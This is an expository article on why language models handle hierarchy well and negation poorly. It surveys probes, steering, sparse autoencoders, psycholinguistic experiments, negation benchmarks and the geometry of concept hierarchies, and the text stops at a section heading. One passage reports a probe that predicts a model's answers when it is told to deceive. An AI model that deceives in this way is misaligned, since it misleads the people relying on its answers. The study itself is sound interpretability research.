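# Why negation is harder than hierarchy for language models to represent: evidence from probes and features

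## What it means for a language model to represent a concept

A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To do this well, it has to handle hierarchy and negation, among other things. Hierarchy means the "is a kind of" relation between concepts, as when a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal. The broader term is called the hypernym and the narrower one the hyponym. Negation is the change that "not", "never" or the "un-" in "unhappy" makes to the content of a sentence. Several research groups have found hierarchy in the internal numbers of language models, as a fairly tidy geometrical arrangement. Negation has proved more difficult. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models (models whose internals anyone can download) and found completions such as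 "An animal that cannot fly is a bird", as if the negation were absent.

To decide whether a model "has" the concept of a fish, or of "not", we have to look at its internal numbers, and the answer depends a good deal on what we accept as evidence.

### From a prompt to a prediction

Given the prompt "A salmon is a", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this example, we assume each word is one token. The model then looks up a starting vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers, each vector has 4,096 numbers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses this model.

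Each layer adds something to the vector at every token position and never starts afresh. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, who leave out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ makes two additions in turn:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The vector $h_\ell$ at one token is that token's activation at layer $\ell$, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attn is the attention block, which adds to the current position a weighted mixture of information from that position and earlier ones. Information can travel between tokens only through attention. MLP is the feed-forward block, which applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. In the salmon prompt, the starting vector of the last token, "a", contains nothing about fish, so attention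 has to bring in information from "salmon". The feed-forward blocks, which often retrieve facts, can supply the link from salmon to fish either before or after attention moves that information.

At the top of a 32-layer model the last token's activation is therefore its starting vector plus 64 additions. Every token $y$ in the vocabulary also has an output vector $\gamma(y)$, and its score is the dot product $h \cdot \gamma(y)$: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the last step as

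$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(h(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt. The word "fish" beats "tool" when the final activation has the larger dot product with the output vector for "fish". And because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, each of the 64 additions raises or lowers the score of "fish" by its own separate amount, at least while one holds the rescaling fixed. Hierarchy suits this kind of bookkeeping rather well. Negation, as will appear, does not.

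### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and activations shift along that direction as the concept becomes more or less present. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace part of its appeal to a 2013 observation about word vectors. "King" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests that gender corresponds to a fixed difference between vectors. Even then, the pattern was inconsistent. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one kind of test but under 30% in a larger one.

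In its strong form the hypothesis covers every concept, so that an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i v_i,$$

with $\alpha_i$ the amount of concept $i$ present. That form looks false. The days of the week, for one, lie on a circle in the activations of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak form covers only some concepts and is close to irrefutable, as Lee and colleagues complain, since a defender can wave off any counterexample as not one of the "some". They ask that each claim name the model, the place inside it, the concept and the test data.

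A probe can miss information that a model represents if it tests for the wrong concept. In a small model that learned to play the board game Othello, linear classifiers trained on the activations distinguished white pieces from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy. The activations did contain the state of the board, but in terms of whose pieces they were. Similarly, a search for a "not" direction might fail only because the model sorts sentences by a related property.

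### Tools for reading and changing an activation

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to recover a property from activations. A linear probe consists of a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, and it answers "yes" when

$$w \cdot h + b > 0.$$

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, and that at some layer the activation was $(3, 1)$ at "salmon" and $(-1, 3)$ at "hammer". A probe for "living thing" with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$ gives salmon $2 \times 3 - 1 \times 1 = 5$ and hammer $2 \times (-1) - 1 \times 3 = -5$, so it classifies both correctly. A heron at $(4, 3)$ also scores 5, because its activation differs from the salmon's only in a direction perpendicular to $w$, and such differences don't affect the score. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation first, then convert the score to a probability with the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns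 a score of 5 into 0.993.

Steering can use the same direction to change an activation. It adds a multiple of a vector during a run, $h' = h + \alpha v$, and the rest of the network runs on the result. Adding $2w = (4, -2)$ to the hammer's activation gives $(3, 1)$, the salmon's. The vector $v$ is usually the average activation over examples with the property minus the average over examples without it. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes a variant that first measures how much of the concept the activation already contains, then adds only the difference from the desired amount. Activation patching instead replaces an activation with one from another run. For example, one records the activation at "salmon" in "A salmon is a", writes it over the activation at "hammer" in "A hammer is a", and checks whether "fish" now becomes more likely than "tool". If it does, the contents of that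 one activation were enough to change the answer. Both methods are causal interventions because they change something inside the model and check the output against a prediction.

The logit lens takes an activation from the middle of the network and treats it as if it were the last one, multiplying it by the output vectors to get scores for next words. Applied layer by layer to the final token of the salmon prompt, it might show "fish" rising from a low rank to first place. Its weakness is that a middle layer may not store information in the format the output step expects. Barez and colleagues also stress that the lens only reads activations, so a word it brings up may play no part in what later layers compute.

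Probes and steering both require the researcher to pick the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to find the concepts by itself. The idea behind it is that a model packs more concepts into an activation than the activation has numbers, by letting their directions overlap slightly, and that only a few of them are present at any one token. The SAE approximates each activation as

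$$h \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0,$$

where the $d_i$ are the directions in its dictionary, $z_i$ is the strength of item $i$ on this token, and $b$ is a constant. Each item with its direction is a feature. In the standard version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_i z_i$, which pushes most strengths to zero. These dictionaries are large: Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, 32 for every number in the activation. On "salmon" one would hope to see a fish feature and perhaps a food feature switch on. A strength cannot go below zero, so there is no such thing as a negative amount of the fish feature.

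### Three grades of evidence

These tools support claims of different strength, and much confusion about negation comes from conflating those claims. A property is decodable if a probe can recover it from activations. The model uses the property if changing it changes the output as predicted. The property may also have its own feature in an SAE dictionary. Lee and colleagues describe the difference between the first two as one between forming a representation and using it.

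Decoding a concept from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model represents it, partly because the probe can learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this effect by training probes to label words with their part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. It then trained the same probes on random labels, with each word in the vocabulary keeping the same label at every occurrence. Information about English could not help with this second task, so the probes had to memorise the labels. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, so its high score on the real task is little evidence about ELMo. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and it is the main reason later work mostly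 prefers linear probes, though 71.2% on random labels still reflects substantial memorising.

A second worry is that the property is in the activation only as a trace of the wording. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the model Chameleon-7B told a spatial task from a logical one with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, because one task used words like "left" and "forward" and the other used "True" and "or". Interventions along the direction under study, however, had their largest effect at a single early layer. As an example of current practice, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with copies trained on shuffled labels, with probes on a random compression of the activation to 64 numbers, and with a classifier given only the words of the text. The probes beat shuffled labels throughout,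 but they did not beat the words-only classifier in every model and layer. The words-only control is the most important one for negation, because the word "not" is in the prompt and a probe could almost certainly detect it.

To get from decodable to used, one has to intervene. The method of *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erases a property and watches what happens to behaviour. For a linear probe the erasure removes the part of the activation that lies along $w$:

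$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

In the two-number example, $\|w\|^2 = 5$, and erasure moves both salmon and hammer to $(1, 2)$, where no probe can separate them. If the model then completes the prompt just as well, the property was presumably not needed at that point. Experiments of this kind on BERT, an early model from Google, showed that high probing accuracy did not mean the model relied on the property to predict words. However, behaviour may also stay the same because the model keeps a second copy of the information elsewhere. A change in behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems, since the erasure may have damaged neighbouring concepts. Steering can cause the same damage, so a careful study repeats the intervention with random directions of the same size.

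Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) made the comparison for individual features in *Decodability is Not Causality*. Their probe predicts whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct will answer "True" or "False" to a factual statement when it is instructed to deceive. They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE by how closely each aligns with the probe's weight vector, then by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to it. The top hundred features in each ranking had 12 in common. Removing features from this overlap flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random features. So the probe direction contained something the model used, mixed with a good deal that it hardly used. This result covers only one model and one task. The flips were also almost entirely from "True" to "False" (86 cases against 4 in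 one sample of 800), so they are evidence that removing the features pushes the model toward "False", but not that it restores honesty.

The third grade also has problems. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations, each 100 numbers long, from 3,200 known directions and trained four kinds of SAE to find those directions. When some directions occurred far more often than others, as in real text, three of the four kinds recovered only 7–9% of them, all of them common, while still accounting for 71% of the variance. So a model can have and use a direction for a property even when the dictionary has no feature for it. Failing to find a feature for the complement of a concept, such as everything that is not a fish, would be weak evidence that the model has no direction for it, because something that specific is probably rare.

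Finding a feature that seems to match a concept doesn't prove that the model represents the concept, either. Korznikov and colleagues used real activations to compare ordinary SAEs with versions in which they fixed part of the SAE at random values or kept it close to them. On an automatic test of interpretability, the partly random versions scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. On a test of causal editing, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. An SAE with tens of thousands of features will contain some that look like negation, so we also need to know how many a partly random SAE would contain, and then whether switching the feature off changes any of the model's answers.

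### Two places to look for the difficulty

In the salmon prompt, separate contributions can simply add up. "Salmon" raises the scores of words related to fish, "is a" raises the scores of words for categories, and "fish" gets both increases. Zhou and colleagues give the example "The Colosseum is in the country of", where "Colosseum" and "country" each independently raise the score of "Italy". The negated prompt, "A salmon is not a", adds a word that can precede any concept. By itself, "not" therefore favours no particular answer, and how it should change the score of "fish" depends entirely on the rest of the sentence.

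A representational explanation of the errors is that the model lacks an adequate internal representation of the negation cue, of the sentence's polarity (whether it affirms or negates), or of "not a fish" as a concept, so later layers have nothing to work with. If so, probes with proper controls should perform poorly, especially on wordings they were not trained on. A structural explanation is that the model has these representations, but using them requires a computation in which one representation changes the effect of another, which hierarchy mostly does not require. Attention and feed-forward blocks can perform this computation, so on this account the model could get negation right but often fails to, and "not" should be easy to decode from activations even when the final answer doesn't reflect it. Each explanation could be true of a different part of the problem.

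## The experiments that first set hierarchy against negation

Psychologists combined hierarchy and negation in short sentences and recorded how people responded long before anyone looked for "not" inside a language model. Computational linguists later gave similar sentences to language models. The model results below date from 2019 to 2023 and concern systems that newer ones have replaced. They measure only outputs, so they can't show whether a model lacked a representation or a computation. Several do establish, however, that a model had the category knowledge it needed and went wrong at the "not".

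### Robins, birds and trees

In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) showed people sentences like "A sparrow is not a vehicle" a piece at a time and asked whether each one was true. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the response to the final noun. Earlier experiments had found that an ill-fitting word, such as "socks" in "He spread the warm bread with socks", makes the voltage more negative, peaking about 400 milliseconds after the word appears. Researchers call this response the N400.

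In affirmative sentences, false endings produced a more negative voltage than true ones. This could be because a sentence like "A sparrow is a vehicle" is false or because its two nouns have little to do with each other. Adding "not" separates these explanations, because "A sparrow is not a vehicle" is true but its nouns still don't match. Among the negated sentences, the true ones produced the more negative voltage. So between about 250 and 450 milliseconds, the brain response depended on whether the nouns matched, regardless of whether the sentence was true. Fischler and colleagues concluded that readers first work out the base proposition, which is the sentence without "not", and then deal with the negation. Reaction times in such experiments fit this account. People usually take longer over negated sentences than affirmative ones, and longer over true negated sentences than false ones.

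*How Does "Not" Affect What We Understand?*, an article from the Association of American Universities, describes a 2024 New York University study that found a similar sequence with adjectives. Participants moved a cursor along a scale to rate phrases such as "really not good". They first moved it toward the affirmative reading, then back to somewhere in the middle, so "not hot" ended up between "hot" and "cold". People, too, seem to start with the base proposition, but they then correct for the "not".

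Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT Is Not*, turned the 1983 materials into a test for BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks in text. She paired each of 18 nouns with one matching and one non-matching category, drawn from a set of 9, and wrote each pair as a sentence with "not" and a sentence without it, for a total of 72 sentences. She tested two versions of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

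For hierarchy, she checked whether the right category was among BERT's five most probable words for the blank in sentences such as "A robin is a ___". Both versions of BERT included it for every noun. The most probable word was the right category only 39% of the time in the smaller version and 44% in the larger, but all the errors repeated the noun, as in "A daisy is a daisy", which is still true.

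Many words can correctly complete "A robin is not a ___", so Ettinger tested negation by comparing the probabilities of one true and one false ending, such as "tree" and "bird". Both versions of BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in 100% of the sentences without "not" and 0% of the sentences with it.

A model unaffected by "not" would produce exactly these numbers, but so would one that lowered the probability of "bird" considerably while still leaving it more probable than "tree". If "bird" starts out a thousand times as probable as "tree", and "not" cuts that ratio to five, the item still counts as a failure. The larger BERT's top five words did change a little, from "bird, robin, person, hunter, pigeon" to "robin, bird, penguin, man, fly". The experiment establishes that "not" never outweighed the association between a noun and its category, but comparing two words is a poor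 way to tell whether "not" had some smaller effect.

### Facts with a "not" inserted

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted "not" or a similar word into fill-in-the-blank facts from the LAMA collection to make 42,867 negated versions. Five models, including two sizes of BERT, completed both versions. The larger BERT answered "dog" for both "A beagle is a type of ___" and "A beagle is not a type of ___". It completed "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", with slightly more confidence than it had for "Birds can ___".

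Kassner and Schütze assumed that a sentence and its negation never share a right answer, so they measured how similar a model's predictions were for the two. They counted how often its first choice stayed the same and computed the correlation between its two full rankings of possible answers. On the largest set of facts, the larger BERT kept its first choice in 45% of pairs, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. One version of ELMo kept its first choice in 89% of pairs, with a rank correlation of about 0.96.

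The paper concludes that the models do not distinguish the two kinds of sentence, which is a bit stronger than its figures for BERT support. On seven of the eight sets of facts, the larger BERT changed its first choice more often than it kept it. Given "Lexus is not owned by ___", for instance, it switched from "Toyota" to "Ferrari", which is correct. But a new first choice may also be wrong or nonsensical, as it often was for dates of birth, and the rankings with and without "not" are still highly correlated. The paper also compares questions that differ only in their subject, such as where Einstein was born and where Newton was born. On most sets, changing the subject altered BERT's ranking more than adding "not" did.

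They also tested whether a shortage of negated sentences in the training text could explain the problem. They trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial language with 200 subjects and 20 adjectives in opposite pairs, using equal numbers of sentences of the form "x is good" and "x is not bad". For 30% of the subjects, the training text contained only the affirmative sentences or only the negated ones, and the model had to supply the others. It correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen and about 20% of the new ones, whether affirmative or negated. When they then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on labelled examples) to classify sentences as true or false, it reached 100% on new sentences. Evidently the network could learn the rule but had not learned it from predicting missing words. But choosing between "true" and "false" is easier than choosing among 20 adjectives,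 so the two scores are not directly comparable.

### When "not" turns an inference around

In these tests the right response to "not" was to avoid a word. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) studies a case where the right response is more specific. Flowers are plants, so "The three children are holding flowers" entails "The three children are holding plants". The reverse doesn't hold, because the plants might be ferns. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. If the children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers, but if they are not holding flowers, they may still be holding ferns.

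To see why, let $F$ be all the situations in which the children hold flowers and $P$ all those in which they hold plants. Every situation in $F$ is also in $P$. Anything outside $P$ must therefore be outside $F$:

$$F \subseteq P \iff P^c \subseteq F^c,$$

where $P^c$ is the complement of $P$. Negation swaps each set for its complement, and the smaller set has the larger complement.

Geiger and colleagues built a dataset, MoNLI, around this reversal. They took sentences from SNLI, a standard dataset for training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and replaced one noun in each with a hypernym or hyponym from WordNet, a hand-made database of word meanings. Each pair of sentences appears in both orders, one with the answer "entailment" and the other with "neutral", so guessing scores 50%. Of the 2,678 examples, 1,476 have no negation and 1,202 have the replaced noun under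 "not".

They first tested four models trained only on SNLI. They then fine-tuned each on some of the negated examples and tested it on negated examples with different nouns. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Model | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | With "not", after fine-tuning | SNLI, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW (ignores word order) | 64.6 | 22.9 | 95.5 | 78.9, 65.9 |
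| BiLSTM (reads words in sequence) | 73.2 | 37.9 | 93.5 | 81.6, 74.6 |
| ESIM (aligns the two sentences) | 86.6 | 39.4 | 96.2 | 87.9, 56.9 |
| BERT | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.0 | 90.8, 90.5 |

BERT did best on the affirmative half and worst on the negated half, where it scored 2.2%, far below the 50% expected by chance. A model that has learned that flowers are plants but doesn't reverse the inference under negation will get every negated example wrong. To score so far below chance, BERT must have had the hierarchy right and applied it in the wrong direction.

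Part of the reason was the training data, since only 38 examples in SNLI have negation in both sentences. But adding another collection with about 18,000 such examples hardly changed the results. Fine-tuning on the negated half of MoNLI did help, even with unfamiliar nouns, though only BERT kept its accuracy on SNLI. However, all the fine-tuning examples contained "not", so a model could have learned to reverse every hypernym relation, with or without "not". Accuracy on the affirmative half after fine-tuning would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only accuracy on SNLI, which is a less direct check.

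The researchers also tested the fine-tuned BERT's internal workings by copying activations from one example to another. They patched the activation at the replaced noun in the second sentence, in the third of 12 layers. If that activation holds the relation between the two nouns, importing the opposite relation should flip the answer, and importing the same relation should leave it unchanged. They ran every pair of examples, about seven million swaps, and searched for groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect. The largest group had 98 members, whereas random effects would be expected to produce essentially no groups larger than 20. So for at least some of the data, this BERT stored the hierarchical relation separately and used it later to get the answer, as a procedure with an explicit reversal step would. The group contains only 98 of the 2,678 examples, but the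 search was incomplete and may have missed larger groups.

Three years later, in 2023, ChatGPT had trouble with the same inference. According to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbots Don't Know What Stuff Isn't*, Kassner told ChatGPT that Alice was not born in Germany and asked whether she was born in Hamburg. ChatGPT replied that it didn't know.

### Answering "False" to every negation

García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, used WordNet to generate 381,300 sentences, about two thirds of them negated. Hypernym relations account for 60,864 of the 381,300, and the rest involve synonyms, opposites, parts of things and a few other relations. They made false statements by replacing one noun in a true relation with an unrelated one, then asked models whether each sentence was true or false. The table's examples are about hypernyms, but its scores, in percent correct, cover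 all the relations.

| | Affirmative, related nouns | Negated, related nouns | Affirmative, unrelated nouns | Negated, unrelated nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "An auction may be a sale in certain contexts" | "An auction is never a sale" | "A breakdown may be a sale in certain contexts" | "A breakdown is never a sale" |
| Right answer | True | False | False | True |
| LLaMA-65B | 96.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 99.3 |
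| Vicuna-13B | 83.1 | 85.1 | 78.0 | 2.6 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 86.1 | 96.1 | 94.6 | 6.2 |

LLaMA-65B, which had no training in following instructions, answered "True" to nearly everything. The results for Flan-T5 and Vicuna, which had such training or training in dialogue, are more informative. Flan-T5 did very well on the first three kinds of sentence but scored only 6.2% on the last, because it answered "False" to almost any sentence with a negation in it. Testing it only on sentences like "An auction is never a sale", which is false, would therefore have wrongly suggested that it could interpret "never". The same bias appeared in sentences about synonyms and opposites. Flan-T5 was right on 98% of negated sentences about synonyms, which are false, but on only 22–26% of negated sentences about opposites, which are true.

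Flan-T5 called "An auction is never a sale" false, whereas a model that ignored "never" would have called it true. The negation therefore affected the output, but it pushed the model toward "false" every time, whether or not the base proposition was true. This differs from the failure Ettinger found in BERT, which ignored negation.

Fine-tuning on 268,505 of the sentences raised Vicuna's overall score to 95.7% on noun pairs it hadn't seen. García-Ferrero and colleagues doubted that it had learned negation, and their follow-up experiments support that doubt. When trained only on affirmative sentences, Vicuna scored 96% on those and 6–7% on negated ones. When trained only on negated sentences, it scored 96% on those and under 5% on affirmative ones. In both cases it must have learned to give one answer for related nouns and the other for unrelated ones, whether or not the sentence was negated.

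Learning also carried over unevenly from one form of negation to another. When the training set combined affirmative sentences with negations of a whole clause ("Kissing is not commonly done by engineers"), Vicuna was right on only 35% of sentences with a negated phrase ("Bricks are made of clay in no context"). When trained on negated phrases, it was right on 95% of sentences with a negated clause. MoNLI had shown that the reversal could extend to new nouns, but extending it to new wordings was evidently harder.

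### Larger models, worse answers

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, found that larger language models often did worse than smaller ones on negated questions, although models normally improve on a task as they grow. Their dataset, NeQA, has 1,718 questions with two options each, such as "Pushing on a pedal isn't an example of?" with the options "speed" and "force". They tested four families of models, including GPT-3, in several sizes and with three kinds of prompt.

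With a plain prompt, accuracy fell as model size increased in three of the four model families, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Accuracy rose with size in all four when the prompt included worked examples that spelled out the reasoning. GPT-3's accuracy fell with size under the plain prompt, fell and then rose (a U shape) when the prompt included a hint, and rose steadily with worked examples.

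Zhang and colleagues explain the curves by splitting the task into two skills. One is answering the original question, at which models improve steadily with size. The other is taking account of the negation, which stays poor up to some size and then improves quickly. The arithmetic is simple enough to write down. Let $q$ be the chance that a model knows the answer to the original question and $n$ the chance that it takes the negation into account, and suppose the two are independent. With two options, a model that ignores "not" gets the negated question right only when it would have got the original wrong. Its accuracy on negated questions is therefore

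$$A = nq + (1-n)(1-q).$$

When $n$ is below one half, $A$ falls as $q$ rises, so knowing more makes the model do worse. Accuracy can then trace a U as model size increases. A small model with $q = 0.6$ and $n = 0$ would score 40%, a medium one with $q = 0.8$ and $n = 0.1$ would score 26%, and a large one with $q = 0.95$ and $n = 0.9$ would score 86%. With better prompts or better training, $n$ rises at smaller model sizes, so only the right-hand side of the U is visible.

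This explains the curves convincingly, but the experiment made a decline likely. Zhang and colleagues drew their 100 questions from those whose original versions larger models answered better. If models ignored "not", they would have to get worse at the negated versions as they got larger. The experiment also measured the second skill by how well models distinguished an original question from its negated version, but a model might do that and still not use the difference when it answers.

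### Whether the questions were fair

Hardly anyone says "A robin is not a tree". People usually negate something a listener might otherwise believe, but most of these test sentences are addressed to no one and correct no such belief. García-Ferrero and colleagues had two native English speakers judge 220 of their sentences. The speakers agreed with about 90% of the true-or-false labels, but one thought only 20% of the sentences were things a person might say, and the other thought 46% were.

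Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, argue that the lack of context undermines the conclusions about BERT. "Birds cannot fly" is false in a biology lesson, but someone looking at ostriches could sensibly say it of them, and it could appear as a wrong option in an exam or as a remark that someone else then contradicts. Human readers assume the biology-lesson context without being told. A model that completes "Birds cannot" with "fly" may have failed to settle on a context rather than failed to understand "cannot".

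So they wrote sentences that supply the context. A model first completes "Jessica is a printer and she likes to ___". If its top completion is "draw", the test then states that Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw, and continues, "However, she does like to ___". Answering "draw" is now wrong, and they used the model's own top completion to make that error as likely as they could. For comparison, they used affirmative versions in which Jessica tries to draw as often as possible.

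The best model, a version of RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) fine-tuned on Wikipedia sentences, repeated the verb in about 52% of affirmative cases and only 8% of negated ones. A model might get a low rate just by avoiding words already in the text, so another test included a second person: "Jessica doesn't like to draw but, unlike her, Cleopatra does like to ___." The RoBERTa models then repeated the verb about 86% of the time, so they were using the information about who disliked what.

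Even after fine-tuning, large BERT repeated the excluded verb in almost 40% of cases when that verb was its top prediction, compared with about 2% when the verb ranked much lower. Adding an irrelevant sentence about the weather raised the best model's error rate to 30%. The task also differs from completing "A robin is not a ___", which requires the model to retrieve a fact from training and then exclude it. "Jessica doesn't like to draw" gives the model a new fact that it only has to carry into the next sentence. Success on this task therefore doesn't show that models failed the robin task only because they lacked context.

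Ettinger's own data bear on the objection too. *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, a 2008 paper by the psychologists Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg, had revisited the 1983 experiment, using some negated sentences that people might naturally say and some less natural ones. Ettinger gave these sentences to BERT. For natural negations such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", the larger version of BERT gave the true ending ("easy") a higher probability than the false one ("difficult") every time. For less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins aren't very ___", it never did. This result fits the pragmatic view, but there were only 16 contexts, apparently eight of each kind. Ettinger suspects that the natural sentences were easier because similar ones are more frequent in the training text, in which case BERT could have completed them from memory. Natural sentences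 tend to be common, so these items can't separate the two explanations.

The objection rules out the broad claim that these models were insensitive to negation, but it doesn't account for the MoNLI results. In MoNLI, the first sentence supplies all the information needed, and the task is only to judge what follows from it.

Some 2026 models are nearly perfect at inferences with negation. But *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, still gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of the cases where they had answered the original question correctly.

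## How hierarchies of concepts appear in a model's vector space

BERT's answers on MoNLI showed that it represented the hierarchy of flowers and plants in some form, but they didn't show how. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) looked for hierarchy in the output vectors $\gamma(y)$, which the model uses to score each word. They first worked out how a hierarchy should appear in these vectors, then tested the prediction on two open-weight models. Critics found much the same pattern for categories made of random words, and their objection is partly valid.

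### From a contrast to a category

Word pairs such as "king" and "queen" determine the direction of a gender vector but not its length. This is because adding any positive multiple of the vector to an activation makes feminine words more probable, and there is no basis for choosing one multiple over another.

The concept "is an animal" has no word pairs like "king" and "queen", which differ only in gender. No word means the same as "dog" except for not being an animal. Park and colleagues therefore define a category's vector by its intended effect when added to the final activation. Adding the "animal" vector should make animal words more probable relative to other words, without changing their probabilities relative to one another. If it made "dog" more probable relative to "cat", the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "dog".

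This requirement has an exact consequence. Write $\ell$ for the animal vector and $g(y)$ for the output vector of the word $y$, after a rescaling explained below. Adding $\ell$ changes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "dog" and "cat" by

$$\ell \cdot \big(g(\text{dog}) - g(\text{cat})\big),$$

which has to be zero. So every animal word must have the same dot product with $\ell$. The same reasoning applies to any two words that are not animals, and Park and colleagues choose the origin so that the value for those words is 0. The gap between the two values then supplies the missing length. They scale $\ell$ so that

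$$\ell \cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} \|\ell\|^2 & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal word,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In a trained model, the words would scatter around these values. Once categories have lengths as well as directions, subtracting one from another gives a definite vector, such as "bird minus animal".

### Choosing the units

Angles between output vectors have no fixed meaning. For example, the vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular. Doubling the first number in every output vector and halving the first number in every final activation leaves all the scores and predictions unchanged. But the two vectors become $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, which are no longer perpendicular because their dot product is 3. Whether two concepts are perpendicular therefore depends on a choice of units that the model's behaviour doesn't determine.

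Park and colleagues want units in which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and whether it is English or French, come out perpendicular. They approximate these units by whitening the output vectors:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y) - \bar\gamma\big).$$

Here $\bar\gamma$ is the average output vector over the vocabulary, and the matrix $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ describes how the vectors vary around it. Whitening shrinks the vectors along directions in which they vary a lot and stretches them along the others, so that they vary equally in every direction. The right angles that Park and colleagues report for Gemma disappear if the average is subtracted but the vectors are not whitened.

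### The step from animal to bird

Suppose the vectors have three numbers, and that

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} = (2, 0, 0), \quad \ell_{\text{bird}} = (2, 1, 0), \quad \ell_{\text{fish}} = (2, 0, 1).$$

The step from animal to bird is $\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}} = (0, 1, 0)$, which is perpendicular to the animal vector. We define the animal reading of a vector as its dot product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, divided by $\|\ell_{\text{animal}}\|^2 = 4$. An activation at $(2, 0, 0)$ has an animal reading of 1. Adding the bird step moves it to $(2, 1, 0)$, which makes it more specific but leaves its animal reading at $4/4 = 1$.

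The words have different vectors from the concepts. By the rule above, the vector for "robin" must have a dot product of 4 with animal, 5 with bird and 0 with fish, and only $(2, 1, -4)$ does. The same rule gives $(2, -4, 1)$ for "salmon" and $(0, 0, 0)$ for "hammer". The table shows how much each word's score changes when one adds a vector to the final activation.

| Vector added | robin | salmon | hammer |
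|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, $(2, 0, 0)$ | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Bird step, $(0, 1, 0)$ | +1 | −4 | 0 |
| Bird, $(2, 1, 0)$ | +5 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector raises both animals' scores equally. The bird step only separates birds from other animals, so adding both raises only the birds' scores. There is no vector for "not an animal" here, since a hammer has an animal reading of zero. But subtracting the animal vector lowers every animal's score by 4 and leaves the hammer's unchanged. Ruling out a category is therefore as easy as favouring it, provided an earlier part of the network has determined that it should be ruled out.

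The right angle in the example is no accident. The bird step represents a contrast between birds and other animals, which lies wholly inside the animal category. Adding the animal vector must leave such contrasts alone, and in the rescaled space this means that the two vectors are perpendicular:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

Park and colleagues prove this for any parent and child concept, assuming that vectors with the required properties exist. Successive steps are also perpendicular to each other, such as the step from organism to animal and the step from animal to bird. The vector for a narrow concept is then a sum of steps, each of which leaves the readings of the broader concepts unchanged. A model that adds the bird vector also adds the animal vector, so it needs no separate operation to infer that a bird is an animal.

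A set of alternatives forms a shape with one corner for each alternative. Two alternatives form a line segment, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron, all of which are polytopes. In the example, bird and fish both have 2 as their first number, so the segment between them is perpendicular to the animal vector. An activation can therefore move along the segment without changing its component along the animal vector.

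### A test on 957 concepts

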